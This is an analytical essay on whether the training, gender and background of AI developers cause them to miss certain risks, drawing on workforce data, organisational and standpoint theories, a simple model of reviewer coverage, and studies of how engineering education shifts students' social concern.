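# How the makeup of AI developers shapes which risks get noticed

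## The claim and the people it concerns

A small workforce builds the world's AI systems, and most of these people trained in computer science, mathematics or engineering. Critics inside and outside the field have argued for years that the makeup of this workforce affects which risks it notices. On this view, a team of similar people catches the failures that people like them would run into or that they were trained to look for, and misses others. The standard example is a vision system that works badly on dark skin and reaches customers because nobody on the team had reason to test for that.

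In its strong form, the claim is that developers have blind spots, meaning kinds of risk they fail to notice more often than other groups with the same information do. Someone could predict these blind spots knowing only what the developers had studied and where they came from. In its weak form, the claim is that the makeup of the workforce affects how much time, money and worry engineers give to each risk, though they know about roughly the same risks as everyone else. If blind spots exist, good will inside a laboratory won't remove them, since nobody can prioritize a risk that hasn't occurred to them. If only the weak form is true, changing budgets or deadlines might do as much as changing staff.

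People who make the argument seldom say which form they mean. Anima Anandkumar, a machine-learning researcher, came close to the strong form in a 2018 interview. *Theories of Parenting and their Application to Artificial Intelligence* (2019) reports her view that the field's lack of diversity makes harms more likely to go unnoticed until a product is released. *The De-democratization of AI* (2020) states the concern more loosely, saying that without diverse perspectives, researchers build models that "do not carefully consider the consequences for minorities or vulnerable populations". That wording fits either form, since a team that fails to consider something carefully may never have thought of it or may have thought about it only briefly.

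Practitioners tend to talk about timing. One participant interviewed for *The role of team diversity in AI systems development* (2026) said that vision systems often struggle with dark-skinned people, and that a team without racial and cultural variety may be slow to recognise the problem and to repair it. This claim about delay falls somewhere between the two forms. It is also one practitioner's account, without a comparison of homogeneous and mixed teams to test it.

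*Bias Smells in AI Software Development* (2026), a study of warning signs that a system may turn out biased, treats a homogeneous team and developers' unawareness of how varied their users are as separate signs. The popular argument conflates them. Either can occur without the other, since a homogeneous team could still study its users closely. The strong form of the claim therefore needs evidence that homogeneous teams are less aware of their users' variety, which can't be shown by counting who is on the team.

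### Who builds AI systems

An AI developer is someone who designs, trains, tests or ships AI systems. Little public data exists on this group, and most commonly cited percentages are based on other groups, such as people who list AI skills on LinkedIn or people who have published a paper.

The closest proxy for engineers at the leading AI laboratories is the job title "member of technical staff", which the laboratories commonly use for roles that mix research with engineering. Men made up 82% of US hires with that title in 2025, according to LinkedIn data in Axios' *Women are missing out on the AI jobs boom* (2026). The figure covers only new hires, and companies outside AI use the title too. Axios also reports that about half of data annotators, who label the examples from which models learn, are women. Annotators' median listed pay is $51,000, compared with $223,000 for technical staff.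 The makeup of "the people who build AI" therefore depends a good deal on whether annotators count, and critics who have design decisions in mind usually leave them out.

The data on individual laboratories are even less complete. Emerson Johnston and Amy Zegart of the Hoover Institution (2026) traced the careers of all 356 researchers credited on the seven main papers from DeepSeek, a leading Chinese laboratory. They could establish affiliations for 271, of whom 145 (53.5%) had only ever worked or studied at Chinese institutions. Eighty of the researchers had some US affiliation, and most of these now work in China. Google's UK arm states in its *Binary Gender Pay Gap Report 2025/26* that it has more men than women in engineering and in senior posts, but the report covers about 7,700 staff across all roles and doesn't count people who work on AI models separately. Briefly's *New ranking*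 describes a chart, built from online profiles and shared on social media, in which Stanford supplies the most OpenAI staff, followed by Berkeley, MIT and Carnegie Mellon. The chart is weak evidence and doesn't show what staff studied.

Broader counts are more reliable but less specific to AI laboratories. LinkedIn's researchers examined about 15,000 companies in 27 countries and found that women held 27% of AI roles at AI companies and 31% of AI roles elsewhere, according to The Star's *AI's lucrative jobs boom is leaving women behind globally* (2026). The Persistent notes that the analysis defines an "AI company" as one where at least a tenth of the jobs are explicitly AI-related. That definition includes a great many firms that have never trained a large model.

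The broadest compilation is the *AI Index Report 2026* from Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI (HAI). One of its datasets identifies people by the papers, datasets and models they have released, and counts about 220,500 authors and inventors in the United States, 50,500 in India and 48,500 in Germany. It leaves out China, which is a serious gap for any claim about the global AI workforce. Women's share ranges from 17.5% in Japan to 32.3% in Saudi Arabia, and has hardly changed in almost every country since 2010. A second dataset, from LinkedIn, covers "AI talent", a much looser category. Stanford HAI finds that men typically make up 65% to 75% of it.

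| People in the count | Women | Engineers at leading laboratories? | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| US hires as "member of technical staff", 2025 | 18% | Closest proxy | Axios |
| US hires into all AI roles, 2025 | 26% | A small part of the count | Axios |
| AI roles at AI companies, 27 countries | 27% | A small part of the count | The Star |
| US authors and inventors, 2025 | 27.7% | Only those with public output | Stanford HAI |
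| US "AI talent" on LinkedIn, 2025 | 34.3% | A small part of the count | Stanford HAI |

The same LinkedIn research, reported by CIO Dive, shows that 91% of AI jobs go to people with at least a bachelor's degree, and more than 95% in the best-paid roles. Among the American authors and inventors, 42% hold a doctorate, compared with under a fifth in India.

AI developers' fields of study are harder to measure than they seem. The usual statistics start from a list of "AI-relevant" majors that the White House drew up for its *AI Talent Report* (2025). The list includes artificial intelligence, computer programming and applied mathematics on the software side, and electrical engineering, condensed-matter physics and industrial engineering on the hardware side. Because the list includes only technical majors, counts based on it can't show how many linguists, nurses or lawyers work on AI systems,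 which is the number a critic of the field's narrowness would most want.

Stanford HAI reports that in 2024 women earned 27% of US bachelor's degrees, 36% of master's degrees and 31% of doctorates in AI software fields, while earning nearly 60% of all US degrees. Black, Hispanic and Native American students make up a smaller share of AI software graduates than of graduates in general, at every level. Asian students make up a larger share, especially among master's graduates. Good data on race among working developers are rarer. Pew Research Center's *How the U.S. Public and AI Experts View Artificial Intelligence* draws partly on a 2024 survey of 1,013 experts, but too few Black or Hispanic experts answered for Pew to report their views separately. Pew attributed this to the makeup of the field, though it also warned that it had not designed the survey to estimate workforce demographics.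 These sources contain little about class, and the closest substitutes, degrees and attendance at elite universities, are poor measures of it.

The American AI pipeline is diverse by nationality. People from abroad earned 67% of the AI software master's degrees in 2024 and 55% of the doctorates. An earlier White House figure, based on a somewhat different definition, put non-citizens at nearly half of AI-relevant doctorates. A workforce can therefore vary little in training and gender but widely in country of origin. Calling it homogeneous predicts very little about its blind spots without saying which of these differences matters for which risk.

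### From school to the laboratory

Women earn 36% of the relevant master's degrees and hold 18% of the technical-staff jobs. The two figures come from different populations, so they aren't stages of one pipeline, but the gap raises the question of whether employers turn women away or women choose other work. The same question applies to beliefs and habits of attention, where it matters more for what people notice. Four processes could give engineers a distinctive outlook, and a single engineer, such as the fictional Karin, could go through all of them.

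At sixteen, Karin likes problems with checkable answers and already thinks that most troubles have a technical fix, so she drops history and takes computing. This is self-selection, in which people choose an occupation based on interests and beliefs they already hold. Schools and employers then filter entrants, which is called selection. A university admits Karin on her mathematics marks, and some years later a laboratory hires her after a coding interview. Nobody asks what she knows about disability or labour law, and classmates who know more about both but write slower code go elsewhere.

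Her degree and first years of work change her too. She learns to treat a failure as something to measure, and complaints without a metric start to seem vague to her. Socialisation is this kind of change in what people value and pay attention to as a result of training and work. Her present job also affects her judgment. She owns shares in the laboratory, her manager wants a launch by June, and she rates the chance of trouble lower than she did a year earlier as a university researcher. If she moved to a regulator, her judgment might shift again within months, even though her upbringing and education would be the same. A role effect is a difference in judgment that comes from someone's present job or employer rather than their background.

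Suppose Karin's team releases a voice assistant that stops listening after a one-second pause, and so cuts off people who stammer. Any of the four processes could be the cause, and each requires different evidence. To detect self-selection, a researcher would have to question Karin at sixteen and compare her with classmates who chose history. To detect selection, they would compare the applicants the laboratory hired with those it rejected. To detect socialisation, they would compare the same people at the beginning and end of their training. For a role effect, the best evidence comes from people who change employers. A survey that questions working engineers only once and finds that they differ from the public is measuring some mixture of all four.

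Selection and role effects also need different remedies. Wider recruitment addresses selection but does much less about a role effect, because the new recruits will have the same shares and the same June deadline.

### Three ways to let a risk through

The team could have released the voice assistant with this fault for any of several reasons. Perhaps nobody thought of people who stammer. Perhaps a tester brought them up, but the team judged that the fault would affect few users, or affect them only mildly. Or perhaps the team agreed that the fault was serious but released the product anyway, because a longer pause made the assistant feel slow and the release date was fixed.

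Developers can fail to notice a risk, rate it too low, or fail to act on it. From outside, all three look the same, because the result is a faulty product and an angry group of users. Only a failure to notice can be a blind spot, and only that failure bears directly on the strong form of the claim. A low rating fits the weak form, but it may also be a reasonable judgment that turned out wrong. Failure to act often has more to do with incentives and authority than with how anyone perceived the risk.

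Writers on the subject often confuse failing to notice a fault with failing to fix it. The practitioner who said that uniform teams are slow to recognise and repair faults in vision systems was describing both failures, but a team might recognise faults quickly and still be very bad at repairing them. Written records are usually the way to tell the two apart. If the fault appears in a test log, an internal message or a published list of known limits from before release, somebody noticed it, whether or not anyone repaired it. The absence of a record is weaker evidence that nobody noticed, because people often don't write down what they notice.

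### What a fair test needs

Karin's case suggests what a study would have to contain before it could settle the strong claim:

1. A comparison group. Engineers miss some risks, as everybody does, and the claim is that they miss particular kinds more often than other people would with the same information.
2. A measure of noticing. A questionnaire that asks how worried someone is about biased decisions has already done the noticing for them. People have to produce the risks themselves, before anyone prompts them.
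3. An independent record of which risks were real. Otherwise a group that lists two hundred far-fetched dangers beats one that lists the five that came true.
4. A way to tell background from employer, for instance by comparing people with the same training in different jobs, or by following people who move.

A record of harms that happened makes engineers look worse at noticing risks than they are. It includes the dangers they missed but leaves out most of the ones they caught, because a danger fixed before release causes no harm to record. The record also depends on who reports harms and to whom.

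Each of the works above supplies part of the evidence. Pew Research Center has comparison groups and found a possible effect of role: 60% of experts at universities had little or no confidence that companies would develop and use AI responsibly, against 39% of experts at private companies. But this difference may be self-selection, since people who distrust companies may avoid working for them. Pew also asked for opinions on topics it had named, so its results show how people rate risks, not which ones they would have noticed unprompted. The practitioners in *The role of team diversity in AI systems development* do describe noticing risks, but from memory, with no comparison group or outside record. The LinkedIn and degree figures describe the workforce, not risks. *The AI Index 2021 Annual Report* (2021) had already stated that the field's lack of diversity contributes to unjust outcomes,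 and noted in the same chapter that scarce public data on the workforce limited any statistical analysis of the effect.

None of these works has all four elements. A study that did might give the same description of an unreleased system to laboratory engineers, university researchers with the same degrees, and people in unrelated occupations such as nursing or insurance, and ask each group to list what could go wrong. A couple of years later, the researchers would score the lists against harms that a third party had recorded and faults that the developer had quietly fixed before launch. Records of those faults would be the hardest part to get, since the developer holds them.

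## Why an occupation might miss some risks

Without such a study, the case that AI developers have blind spots rests largely on theories about occupations and organisations in general. Most of these theories predate today's AI industry and were developed to explain other groups, such as factory owners, missile engineers and laboratory scientists. They also differ on who has the blind spots and why, and one implies that the makers of a technology doubt it more than its keenest users do.

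### Organisations that fill up with similar people

In *The People Make the Place* (1987), the organisational psychologist Benjamin Schneider argued that an organisation's behaviour depends more on its people than on its structure or technology. He also explained how those people become alike. People apply to organisations that seem to share their interests and values, the organisation hires applicants who resemble its staff, and those who fit badly leave. In *The People Make the Place Complicated* (2008), Jackson and Chung write that this attraction-selection-attrition cycle gradually makes staff more similar psychologically.

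Attraction and selection are the self-selection and selection in Karin's story, applied to a single employer. Attrition is a third process. Suppose a colleague of hers keeps asking how well the voice assistant works for people who stammer. People listen politely each time, and after a year he takes a job at a hospital. The laboratory didn't turn him away, and its hiring figures look the same as before, but it has lost the person most likely to notice that kind of fault.

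Schneider thought that founders have a lasting influence because their goals attract the first recruits, who then attract others. His model predicts that a laboratory's staff grow more alike as it ages and that laboratories differ from one another. A laboratory founded by people who fear catastrophic accidents would keep recruiting people who look for such risks, while one founded to sell a consumer product might not. If every laboratory missed the same risks, the cause would more likely lie in the occupation than in how any one laboratory recruits.

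Researchers testing the model often have trouble separating the effects of occupation and employer. Personality and values are related to choice of occupation, as Jackson and Chung point out, so a company full of engineers may look uniform simply because it employs engineers. In *Do People Make the Place?*, Bretz, Ash and Dreher tested the attraction step by giving each participant job offers from two organisations. People who chose different organisations differed in their need for achievement but not in any other need the experiment measured, which is weak support for that step. In *Organization and Occupation Influences in the Attraction-Selection-Attrition Process*, Schaubroeck, Ganster and Jones (1998) studied 681 people in five organisations and found that the link between personality and wanting to leave depended on both the employer and the occupation.

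Schneider's early writings dealt with personality and left out gender and race. In 1995 he and two colleagues wrote that the predictions apply equally well to demographic differences. Jackson and Chung are more careful, reporting little evidence that personality or thinking style is linked to gender or ethnicity. They note, though, that men and women, and people from different ethnic backgrounds, have different experiences that are likely to affect their perspectives. But choice of curriculum is linked to personality, attitudes and thinking style. This suggests that AI developers with the same degree are more likely to think alike than those of the same gender.

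### Trained incapacity

Engineers could also come to overlook the same risks during their degrees or after they were hired. The American economist Thorstein Veblen coined the phrase "trained incapacity" for this kind of inability in *The Instinct of Workmanship* (1914). He applied it mainly to businessmen. The owners of large factories spent their days on prices and deals and left others to run the plant. Veblen thought this made them less and less able to understand what the machinery required, although they kept the final say over it. He counted engineers among the workmen, whom he considered less affected because their daily work did not require them to think as strictly in terms of money.

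Veblen thought trained incapacity might explain less of the trouble in industry than a "habitual, and conventionally rightful, disregard of other than pecuniary considerations". A factory owner with a trained incapacity doesn't see that his plant is harming the town, while one with the habitual disregard may see the harm but consider it none of his business. Wais, in *Trained Incapacity*, treats the two as aspects of the same thing, since a constant focus on money leads people to ignore other things. That may well be how the disregard begins, but a test for blind spots has to separate them, because an owner who sees the harm and disregards it could list it if asked.

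The wider meaning of the phrase comes from the literary theorist Kenneth Burke, who wrote in 1935 that "one's very abilities can function as blindnesses". Burke's example was chickens that have learned to come for food when a bell rings. If the farmer later rings the bell to punish them, they still come, and the better trained they are, the more likely they are to do so. Similarly, an engineer who has learned that a rising test score means a better system may not notice that the system works poorly for people who stammer if the test contains no recordings of them.

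On this theory, the gap comes from socialisation, so it should grow with years of training and practice. It should also be about the same in men and women, or in Americans and Chinese, who took the same degree and do the same work, so recruiting a wider range of people into the same courses would do little to close it. Veblen's own version also predicts that the managers who set the launch date should have a narrower view than the engineers who work to it, though critics of engineers seldom mention this. Experiments on selective perception, in which people from different occupations read the same case, test for something close to trained incapacity.

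### Who bears the harm, and who may criticise

Standpoint theory gives a reason, which Schneider and Veblen do not, to expect that engineers would overlook harms to some groups more than harms to others. The philosopher Sandra Harding argued in *Whose Science? Whose Knowledge?* (1991) that people's position in society affects which questions occur to them. She recommended that research start from the lives of people with little power, who encounter facts that others do not. Suppose a benefits office buys a program that flags possible fraud. The team that built it knows its error rate but may not know, as a claimant whose payments stopped does, that the appeal takes eleven weeks and the rent is due in four.

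Harding thought that people work out a standpoint by reflecting together on their situation, and that nobody has such knowledge automatically. Donna Haraway, in *Situated Knowledges* (1988), argued that everyone sees the world from some position, but she also warned against romanticising the view of the powerless, which needs criticism like any other. Neither view gives reason to expect that one woman on an engineering team will notice whatever affects women.

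The theory predicts that developers miss failures that affect people unlike themselves, but are no worse than anyone else at noticing failures that would affect them too. They would therefore worry early about a coding assistant that deletes files, and late about a fraud detector that confuses two claimants with similar names. The theory gives much less guidance about a catastrophe that would harm everyone. It also doesn't easily account for knowledge that only developers have. A claimant whose payments stop may have no way to learn that a model was involved, let alone that the fault affects thousands of other people.

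Helen Longino, another philosopher of science, put less weight on individuals and more on how a community handles criticism. In *Science as Social Knowledge* (1990), she argued that data support a hypothesis only together with background assumptions, and that an assumption shared by everyone in a field is very hard for its members to see. Criticism from people who don't share the assumption can expose it, under four conditions. The community must have recognised places for criticism, it must respond to criticism, critics and defenders must share some standards, and intellectual authority must be roughly equal among qualified people.

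These conditions make the mix of staff a poor guide to how well a laboratory notices risks. A laboratory with very similar staff could do fairly well if it published its test results and answered its critics, while a mixed one could do badly if junior staff kept quiet or confidentiality rules kept outsiders from seeing enough to criticise. To test Longino's account, a researcher would have to track what happened to objections after people raised them.

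### Promoters and Protectors

Lennart Sjöberg, a Swedish psychologist who studied how people judge risks, divided experts into Promoters, who develop or run a technology, and Protectors, whose job is to guard people against its harms. He expected Promoters to rate the technology's risks lower than Protectors do, even when both groups know the subject well.

In a laboratory, the engineers training a model would be Promoters. The red team, whose members try to provoke failures, would nominally be Protectors, though they have the same employer. If Sjöberg's division holds for AI, two people with identical degrees should rate risks differently once one works on the product and the other at a regulator. As with Pew's university and company experts, such a difference could be a role effect or self-selection. The same two explanations apply to differences between upstream experts, who create a technology,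 and downstream experts, who study or regulate its effects. Either way, the division concerns how experts rate risks presented to them, so it supports the weak form of the claim about AI developers but does not settle the strong form.

### The certainty trough

Donald MacKenzie, a sociologist of technology, gave reasons to expect more doubt among a technology's makers. For *Inventing Accuracy* (1990), his history of nuclear missile guidance, he drew on 140 interviews with guidance engineers, military officers and defence officials. In *The Certainty Trough* (1998), he disputed the common assumption that those closest to a technology trust it most and that the ignorant fear it. He called this an oversimplification and drew a different curve relating people's doubt about a technology to their distance from it.

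The curve plots how uncertain people are about a technology against their distance from making it. The makers are moderately uncertain because they know which tests went badly and which numbers are based on guesses. People one step away are committed to the technology but didn't make it, such as the officers who rely on a missile or the officials who paid for it. They see the finished figures and are the least uncertain, which gives the curve its trough. Uncertainty is highest among people far from the work who distrust the institution behind it or favour a rival technology.

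If the trough applies to AI, the engineers who trained a model should doubt it more than the executives, salespeople and enthusiastic customers around them do. Sjöberg groups engineers and salespeople together as Promoters, so surveying them separately within one company would show whether the distinction matters. But MacKenzie studied confidence that a technology works as its makers say. A guidance engineer can doubt that a missile will land within a hundred metres of its target without thinking about who lives nearby. This kind of doubt should help AI developers notice errors and unreliable behaviour, but there is less reason to expect it to help them notice harms from a system that works reliably, such as a town's translators losing their jobs.

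Makers are not always the best judges, even of accuracy. The anthropologist Myanna Lahsen (2005) observed and interviewed climate modellers and the atmospheric scientists around them, and found the modellers sometimes less able than some users to identify the shortcomings of their own models. She also found it hard to say who counted as a producer, because several sites contribute to a climate model and producers and users overlap. The same difficulty arises with AI, where one company may build a product on a model that a second company trained with labels from a third. The first company's engineers make the product but are committed users of the model, and the trough gives opposite predictions for those two positions.

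Engineers' public statements may not match their private doubts either. Galanos (2023), in *Expectations and Expertise in Artificial Intelligence*, interviewed 25 British AI specialists between 2017 and 2019. The specialists said hype might harm their research by leading people to expect or fear more than the field could deliver. Many also admitted slightly exaggerating their promises to win funding. A survey based on funding applications would place these specialists in the trough, but a private interview might not.

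### Ten reviewers with the same gap

Simple arithmetic helps show how much a shared gap would matter. Suppose ten people review a system before release, and each notices any given risk with probability 0.3, independently of the others. All ten miss a risk with probability 0.7¹⁰, or about 0.03, so together they notice about 97% of the risks, even though each reviewer alone notices only 30%.

Suppose instead that 20% of the risks are invisible to all ten reviewers, and that each reviewer has a 0.375 chance of noticing any of the others. Each reviewer's average is still 0.8 × 0.375 = 0.3, so testing any one of them would show no change. But the group would now notice 0.8 × (1 − 0.625¹⁰), or 79%, of the risks, and adding more reviewers of the same kind could never raise that above 80%. An eleventh such reviewer would add about 0.3 percentage points. An outsider who notices every kind of risk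 with probability 0.3 would add about 6, almost all of them from the 20% of risks that the others can't see.

Even an outsider who noticed only a little over 1% of all risks, spread evenly over every kind, would add as much as the eleventh insider does. This is the best argument for bringing in people from elsewhere, and it works whether or not they are wiser than engineers.

A total gap is an extreme case, however. If each reviewer has a 5% chance of noticing each risk in the fifth that their occupation tends to miss, and a 36.25% chance for each of the rest, the average stays at 30%. The group then notices 87% of all the risks, and the outsider's advantage shrinks.

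| | No shared gap | Partial gap | Total gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance per reviewer on the awkward fifth of risks | 0.3 | 0.05 | 0 |
| Chance per reviewer on the other risks | 0.3 | 0.3625 | 0.375 |
| Ten reviewers together notice | 97% | 87% | 79% |
| An eleventh similar reviewer adds | 0.8 points | 0.9 points | 0.3 points |
| An outsider adds | 0.8 points | 3.9 points | 6.2 points |

The calculation assumes that reviewers work independently on the risks they can see, that every risk counts equally, and that the outsider has no gap of their own. It also assumes that whoever notices a risk reports it and that false alarms have no downside. Some of these assumptions would fail for real outsiders. They may lack access to the system, and they may not stay, since Jackson and Chung report that diversity at work can increase conflict and turnover as well as innovation.

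The 20% is also an assumption. The arithmetic shows why a shared gap would be a serious problem and why testing reviewers one at a time wouldn't reveal it, but it isn't evidence that AI developers have one. If they have no shared gap, adding an outsider helps exactly as much as adding another engineer.

### Whether diversity beats ability

In *Groups of diverse problem solvers can outperform groups of high-ability problem solvers* (2004), Lu Hong and Scott Page argued mathematically that a team drawn at random from a varied pool of capable problem solvers does better than a team of the pool's best individual performers. People arguing for wider recruitment into computer science have since cited the result.

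In the computer version, solvers search for a high value on a ring of 2,000 places, each with a random value. Each solver is a small program with three numbers, say 2, 7 and 11. It checks the places 2, 7 and 11 steps ahead, moves whenever one of them has a higher value, and stops when none does. In a team, the next solver starts where the last one stopped. According to the University of Michigan's *Diverse groups find better solutions to problems, U-M researcher says*, random teams of 10, 20 and 40 solvers beat teams of the best solvers on average. The best solvers tend to have similar numbers, so they get stuck in the same places, much as the ten reviewers miss the same fifth of the risks. In *Making the Difference*, Page later described the benefit as superadditive, because a combination of tools can achieve more than the tools do separately.

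The mathematician Abigail Thompson, in *Does Diversity Trump Ability?*, called Hong and Page's arguments "fundamentally flawed". As they stated it, their theorem fails when two solutions have the same value, because a team can then alternate between them forever. Adding an assumption that rules out ties fixes this. Her more damaging objection is that the repaired theorem has very little content, because its assumptions settle the outcome in advance. Hong and Page assume that for every solution short of the best, somebody in the pool can improve on it, so a large enough random team always reaches the best one. They also assume that no single solver always gets there. Because the same solver can be drawn repeatedly from a very large pool, the team of "best" solvers ends up as copies of one individual. The theorem therefore compares a team that always finds the best solution with a single solver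 who sometimes doesn't.

Thompson also argued that the simulation shows that randomness helps in searching, which computer scientists already knew, and not that diversity helps. Defenders replied that the simulation draws solvers at random only to get a mixed team, and that the team succeeds because its methods are mixed. Patrick Grim and colleagues (2019) then varied the ring. When its values are entirely random, a solver that does well on one ring is not especially likely to do well on the next, so choosing the best performers gains little. When they made neighbouring values more alike, ability carried over better and teams of the best solvers could win. In *Modeling cognitive diversity in group problem solving*, Reijula and Kuorikoski (2022) replicated the models and concluded that diversity may sometimes beat ability, but that these models can't reliably show whether or when it does.

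Looking for risks in an AI system probably falls somewhere between the two kinds of ring. Skill at finding security holes carries over from one product to the next, which favours hiring the best testers, but knowing how a benefits office treats a late form may be useful only once. Diversity in Hong and Page's model means differences in search methods, so a team that varied in gender and nationality but had learned the same methods on the same courses would count as uniform.

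Their solvers all agree on the value of every place on the ring, so when one finds a better place, the whole team moves there without discussion. Human reviewers lack this advantage. A tester who tells Karin's team about people who stammer still has to persuade the others that the fault is serious. If they rate it as minor, the team loses the benefit of having someone who noticed it.

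## Who becomes an engineer and what training changes

Whether Karin's colleagues take the tester seriously may depend on attitudes they had at sixteen, when they chose their subjects, or on attitudes they picked up in engineering school. Studies of students can separate self-selection from socialisation better than studies of working engineers can. But most of these studies concern engineers in general rather than AI developers, and usually measure how much students care about a problem, not whether they would notice it.

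### Before university

In 1991 Lennart Sjöberg and Britt-Marie Drottz-Sjöberg published a study of 380 Swedish high school students, who gave their attitudes to nuclear power and rated a range of nuclear and non-nuclear risks. Those specialising in technology or economics worried least about nuclear risks and had the most favourable attitudes, years before any of them could have trained as nuclear experts. The researchers suggested that future experts come from groups that already, in adolescence, rate the technology's risks lower than other people do.

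The economics students complicate this account, since they had no special knowledge of reactors and were not training to build them. Their attitudes may have had more to do with trust. Students who did not worry about nuclear power trusted the people in charge and stressed the advanced knowledge and skill behind it. Girls also tended to rate risks higher than boys did, so if most of the technology students were boys, sex would explain part of the difference between courses. The students had also already begun to specialise, so their teachers had had some time to influence them.

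Still, the study suggests that engineering school doesn't explain everything distinctive about how engineers perceive risk. But like Pew's survey, it covers only how people rated risks that the researchers had already named.

Interests also affect who applies to study engineering. *Men and Things, Women and People* (Su, Rounds and Armstrong, 2009) combined results from 503,188 people who had taken one of 47 interest inventories, which are questionnaires about the activities people would like to do. On average, men preferred working with things and women preferred working with people. The effect size, *d*, was 0.93. This is the difference between the two averages divided by the standard deviation, a measure of how widely individuals vary. If both groups' scores follow bell curves of the same width, a randomly chosen man leans further towards things than a randomly chosen woman about 74% of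 the time. Men also showed more interest in engineering, with a *d* of 1.11 (about 78% of the time), and in mathematics, with a *d* of 0.34 (about 60%).

These are large differences by the standards of psychology, and they may help explain why so few women apply for engineering jobs. We can learn less from them about how engineers differ from everyone else, because Su and colleagues compared men with women, not future engineers with other people. The size of the gap also depends on the questionnaire. Some publishers dropped or rewrote questions that men and women answered very differently, and Su and colleagues found that such methods can shrink the gap substantially. *Interests, Gender, and Science*, a commentary on later research of this kind, calls the label *things versus people* inaccurate and misleading.

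The standard categories also fit AI work poorly. In the scheme Su and colleagues used, a machine-learning researcher would probably score high on "Investigative" interest. But that category includes the social sciences and medicine as well as mathematics and physics, so it wouldn't distinguish the researcher from a sociologist. A liking for machines is also a poor guide to which hazards someone will notice. An engineer fascinated by voice assistants might test one on every accent and speech pattern she can find, just to see where it fails.

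Comparisons between branches of engineering give better evidence that students choose fields that fit attitudes they already hold. *Measures of Ethics and Social Responsibility Among Undergraduate Engineering Students* (Howland, Jesiek and colleagues, 2024) describes work by Canney and Bielefeldt at five US institutions. Environmental engineering students had more positive attitudes to social responsibility than civil engineering students, who had more positive attitudes than mechanical engineering students. The differences were greatest in the first year. If the courses had caused these differences, they should have started small and grown.

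### What four years of engineering school changed

The best-known evidence that training itself changes engineering students comes from Erin Cech, a sociologist who also has a degree in electrical engineering. *Culture of Disengagement in Engineering Education?* (2014) followed 326 students at MIT, the University of Massachusetts, Smith College and Olin College. Cech asked how much three things mattered to a successful career: understanding how people use machines, knowing what effects technology has, and an engineer's professional and ethical responsibilities. A fourth measure, called social consciousness, combined how much students personally valued improving society, being active in their community, promoting racial understanding and helping others in need.

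The students filled in surveys once a year for four years and again 18 months after graduation, according to EdTech Magazine (2013). In an interview with the professional engineers' society NSPE, *Does Engineering School Lower Student Concern for Public Welfare?* (2014), Cech said she compared three points: the first year, the third or fourth year, and 18 months after graduation for those who took engineering jobs. Ratings on all four measures fell significantly during the degree. Goldenkoff and Cech later noted in *Are tomorrow's engineers ready to face AI's ethical challenges?* that the ratings didn't recover among graduates who went into engineering.

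Average social consciousness fell modestly, from 2.94 to 2.74. The standard errors imply a drop of about a quarter of a standard deviation, far smaller than the gap between men's and women's interest in engineering. The students also did not end up indifferent. Cech's regression predicts that, at the later survey, a white man at MIT with an average family income would rate professional and ethical responsibilities at nearly 4 out of 5.

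The answers to the three career questions also have a less worrying interpretation, because the questions were about what makes a career successful. A student who learns from summer jobs that employers promote people for other reasons could lower her rating of "understanding how people use machines" while caring about it as much as before. This explanation is less plausible for the social consciousness questions, which were about what mattered to the students personally.

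Cech found less variation between colleges than she expected. The students' later ratings were mostly similar, even though MIT is an elite technical university, Olin teaches only engineering and Smith is a liberal arts college for women. The one clear exception was that Smith students rated professional and ethical responsibilities about half a point higher than MIT students did. But over half the sample came from MIT, and the other three colleges supplied only about 45 to 55 students each, too few to detect modest differences.

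At the later survey, women scored 0.29 points higher than men on social consciousness, and most other differences between demographic groups were too small to distinguish from chance. When Cech adjusted for the students' first-year scores, the gap between women and men shrank to 0.17 points and was no longer statistically significant at the usual level. Men and women therefore seem to have changed by similar amounts, as the theory of trained incapacity predicts.

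Students who reported early on that their programme emphasised ethical and social issues later gave higher ratings on all four measures. In an earlier paper from the project, *Trained To Disengage?* (2010), Cech described the link between emphasis and attitudes as causal. That may be right, but the students reported the emphasis themselves, and a student who already cares about ethics is probably more likely to remember a lecture on it.

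### Why students might learn to set such questions aside

Cech attributed the decline to a "culture of disengagement" in engineering, which treats public welfare as a side issue. She thought three beliefs sustain it.

Depoliticisation is the belief that engineers can and should keep social and political questions out of technical work. For example, a lecturer might ask a class to detect the end of a spoken sentence, using a file of recordings, without saying whose voices they are. If a student asked, the question would be treated as one for the weekly ethics course.

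The second belief Cech describes is the technical/social dualism, which treats technical and social skills as separate and values the technical ones more. Students who hold this belief see the classmate who builds the most accurate detector as a real engineer and the one who interviews people who stammer as merely good with people. They may then compete for the technical work because it earns more respect, leaving nobody to do the interviews.

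Cech uses "meritocracy" to mean the belief that talent and effort decide who succeeds, so that people who do badly are mainly to blame for it. Cech told NSPE that this belief makes conversations about public welfare seem illegitimate, because if the poor are responsible for poverty, engineers have no obvious reason to address it. The belief applies less directly to the voice assistant, since few people would blame someone for stammering. It might matter more for a system that scores loan applicants, where a developer could assume an applicant deserved a low score and never check the model.

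Cech attributes the decline to these beliefs, but none of her four measures covered them, so the decline could have had another cause, such as debt, tiredness or growing older.

These findings also fit both forms of the claim about blind spots. eCampus News (2014) reported that Cech was concerned that graduates see public welfare problems as irrelevant when designing a product, not that they are unaware of them. That supports the weak form. But a habit of leaving certain questions out could eventually stop people from thinking of them, which would fit the strong form. Glessmer (2025), in *Currently reading Cech (2014)*, quotes Cech's suggestion that public welfare considerations can "get defined out of engineering problems". A team that has defined a problem this way has little reason to look for faults related to the considerations it left out.

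### Later students did not show the same decline

Howland and colleagues tried to reproduce part of Cech's result. They surveyed 757 first-year students at four other US universities in 2015, and again in 2017 and 2019. Four of their questions closely matched Cech's social consciousness scale.

| | Cech | Howland and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Universities | MIT, Massachusetts, Smith, Olin | Arizona State, Brigham Young, Colorado School of Mines, Purdue |
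| Students compared | 326 | 278 |
| Social consciousness, first year | 2.94 | 2.97 |
| Social consciousness, final year | 2.74 | 2.95 |

Cech describes a five-point scale and Howland and colleagues used a four-point one, so the levels in the table aren't strictly comparable, but this is unlikely to explain why one group's score fell and the other's barely moved. Other answers were consistent with this. By their final year, more students disagreed that an engineer's first duty is to the employer, and more disagreed that users are completely responsible for surprising and risky uses of new technologies. Their average score on eight questions about ethical knowledge and judgment rose slightly, from 5.6 to 5.9.

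Only 226 of the original 757 students answered all three surveys. Those who dropped out of the study had given similar answers at the start, but students who lost interest in ethics during the degree may also have lost interest in answering a half-hour survey about it. The last survey also excluded anyone who had switched to a subject outside engineering and technology. Cech's follow-up after graduation similarly covered only people who took engineering jobs. If the most socially concerned graduates went elsewhere, as the attraction-selection-attrition model would predict, neither study would show what happened to them.

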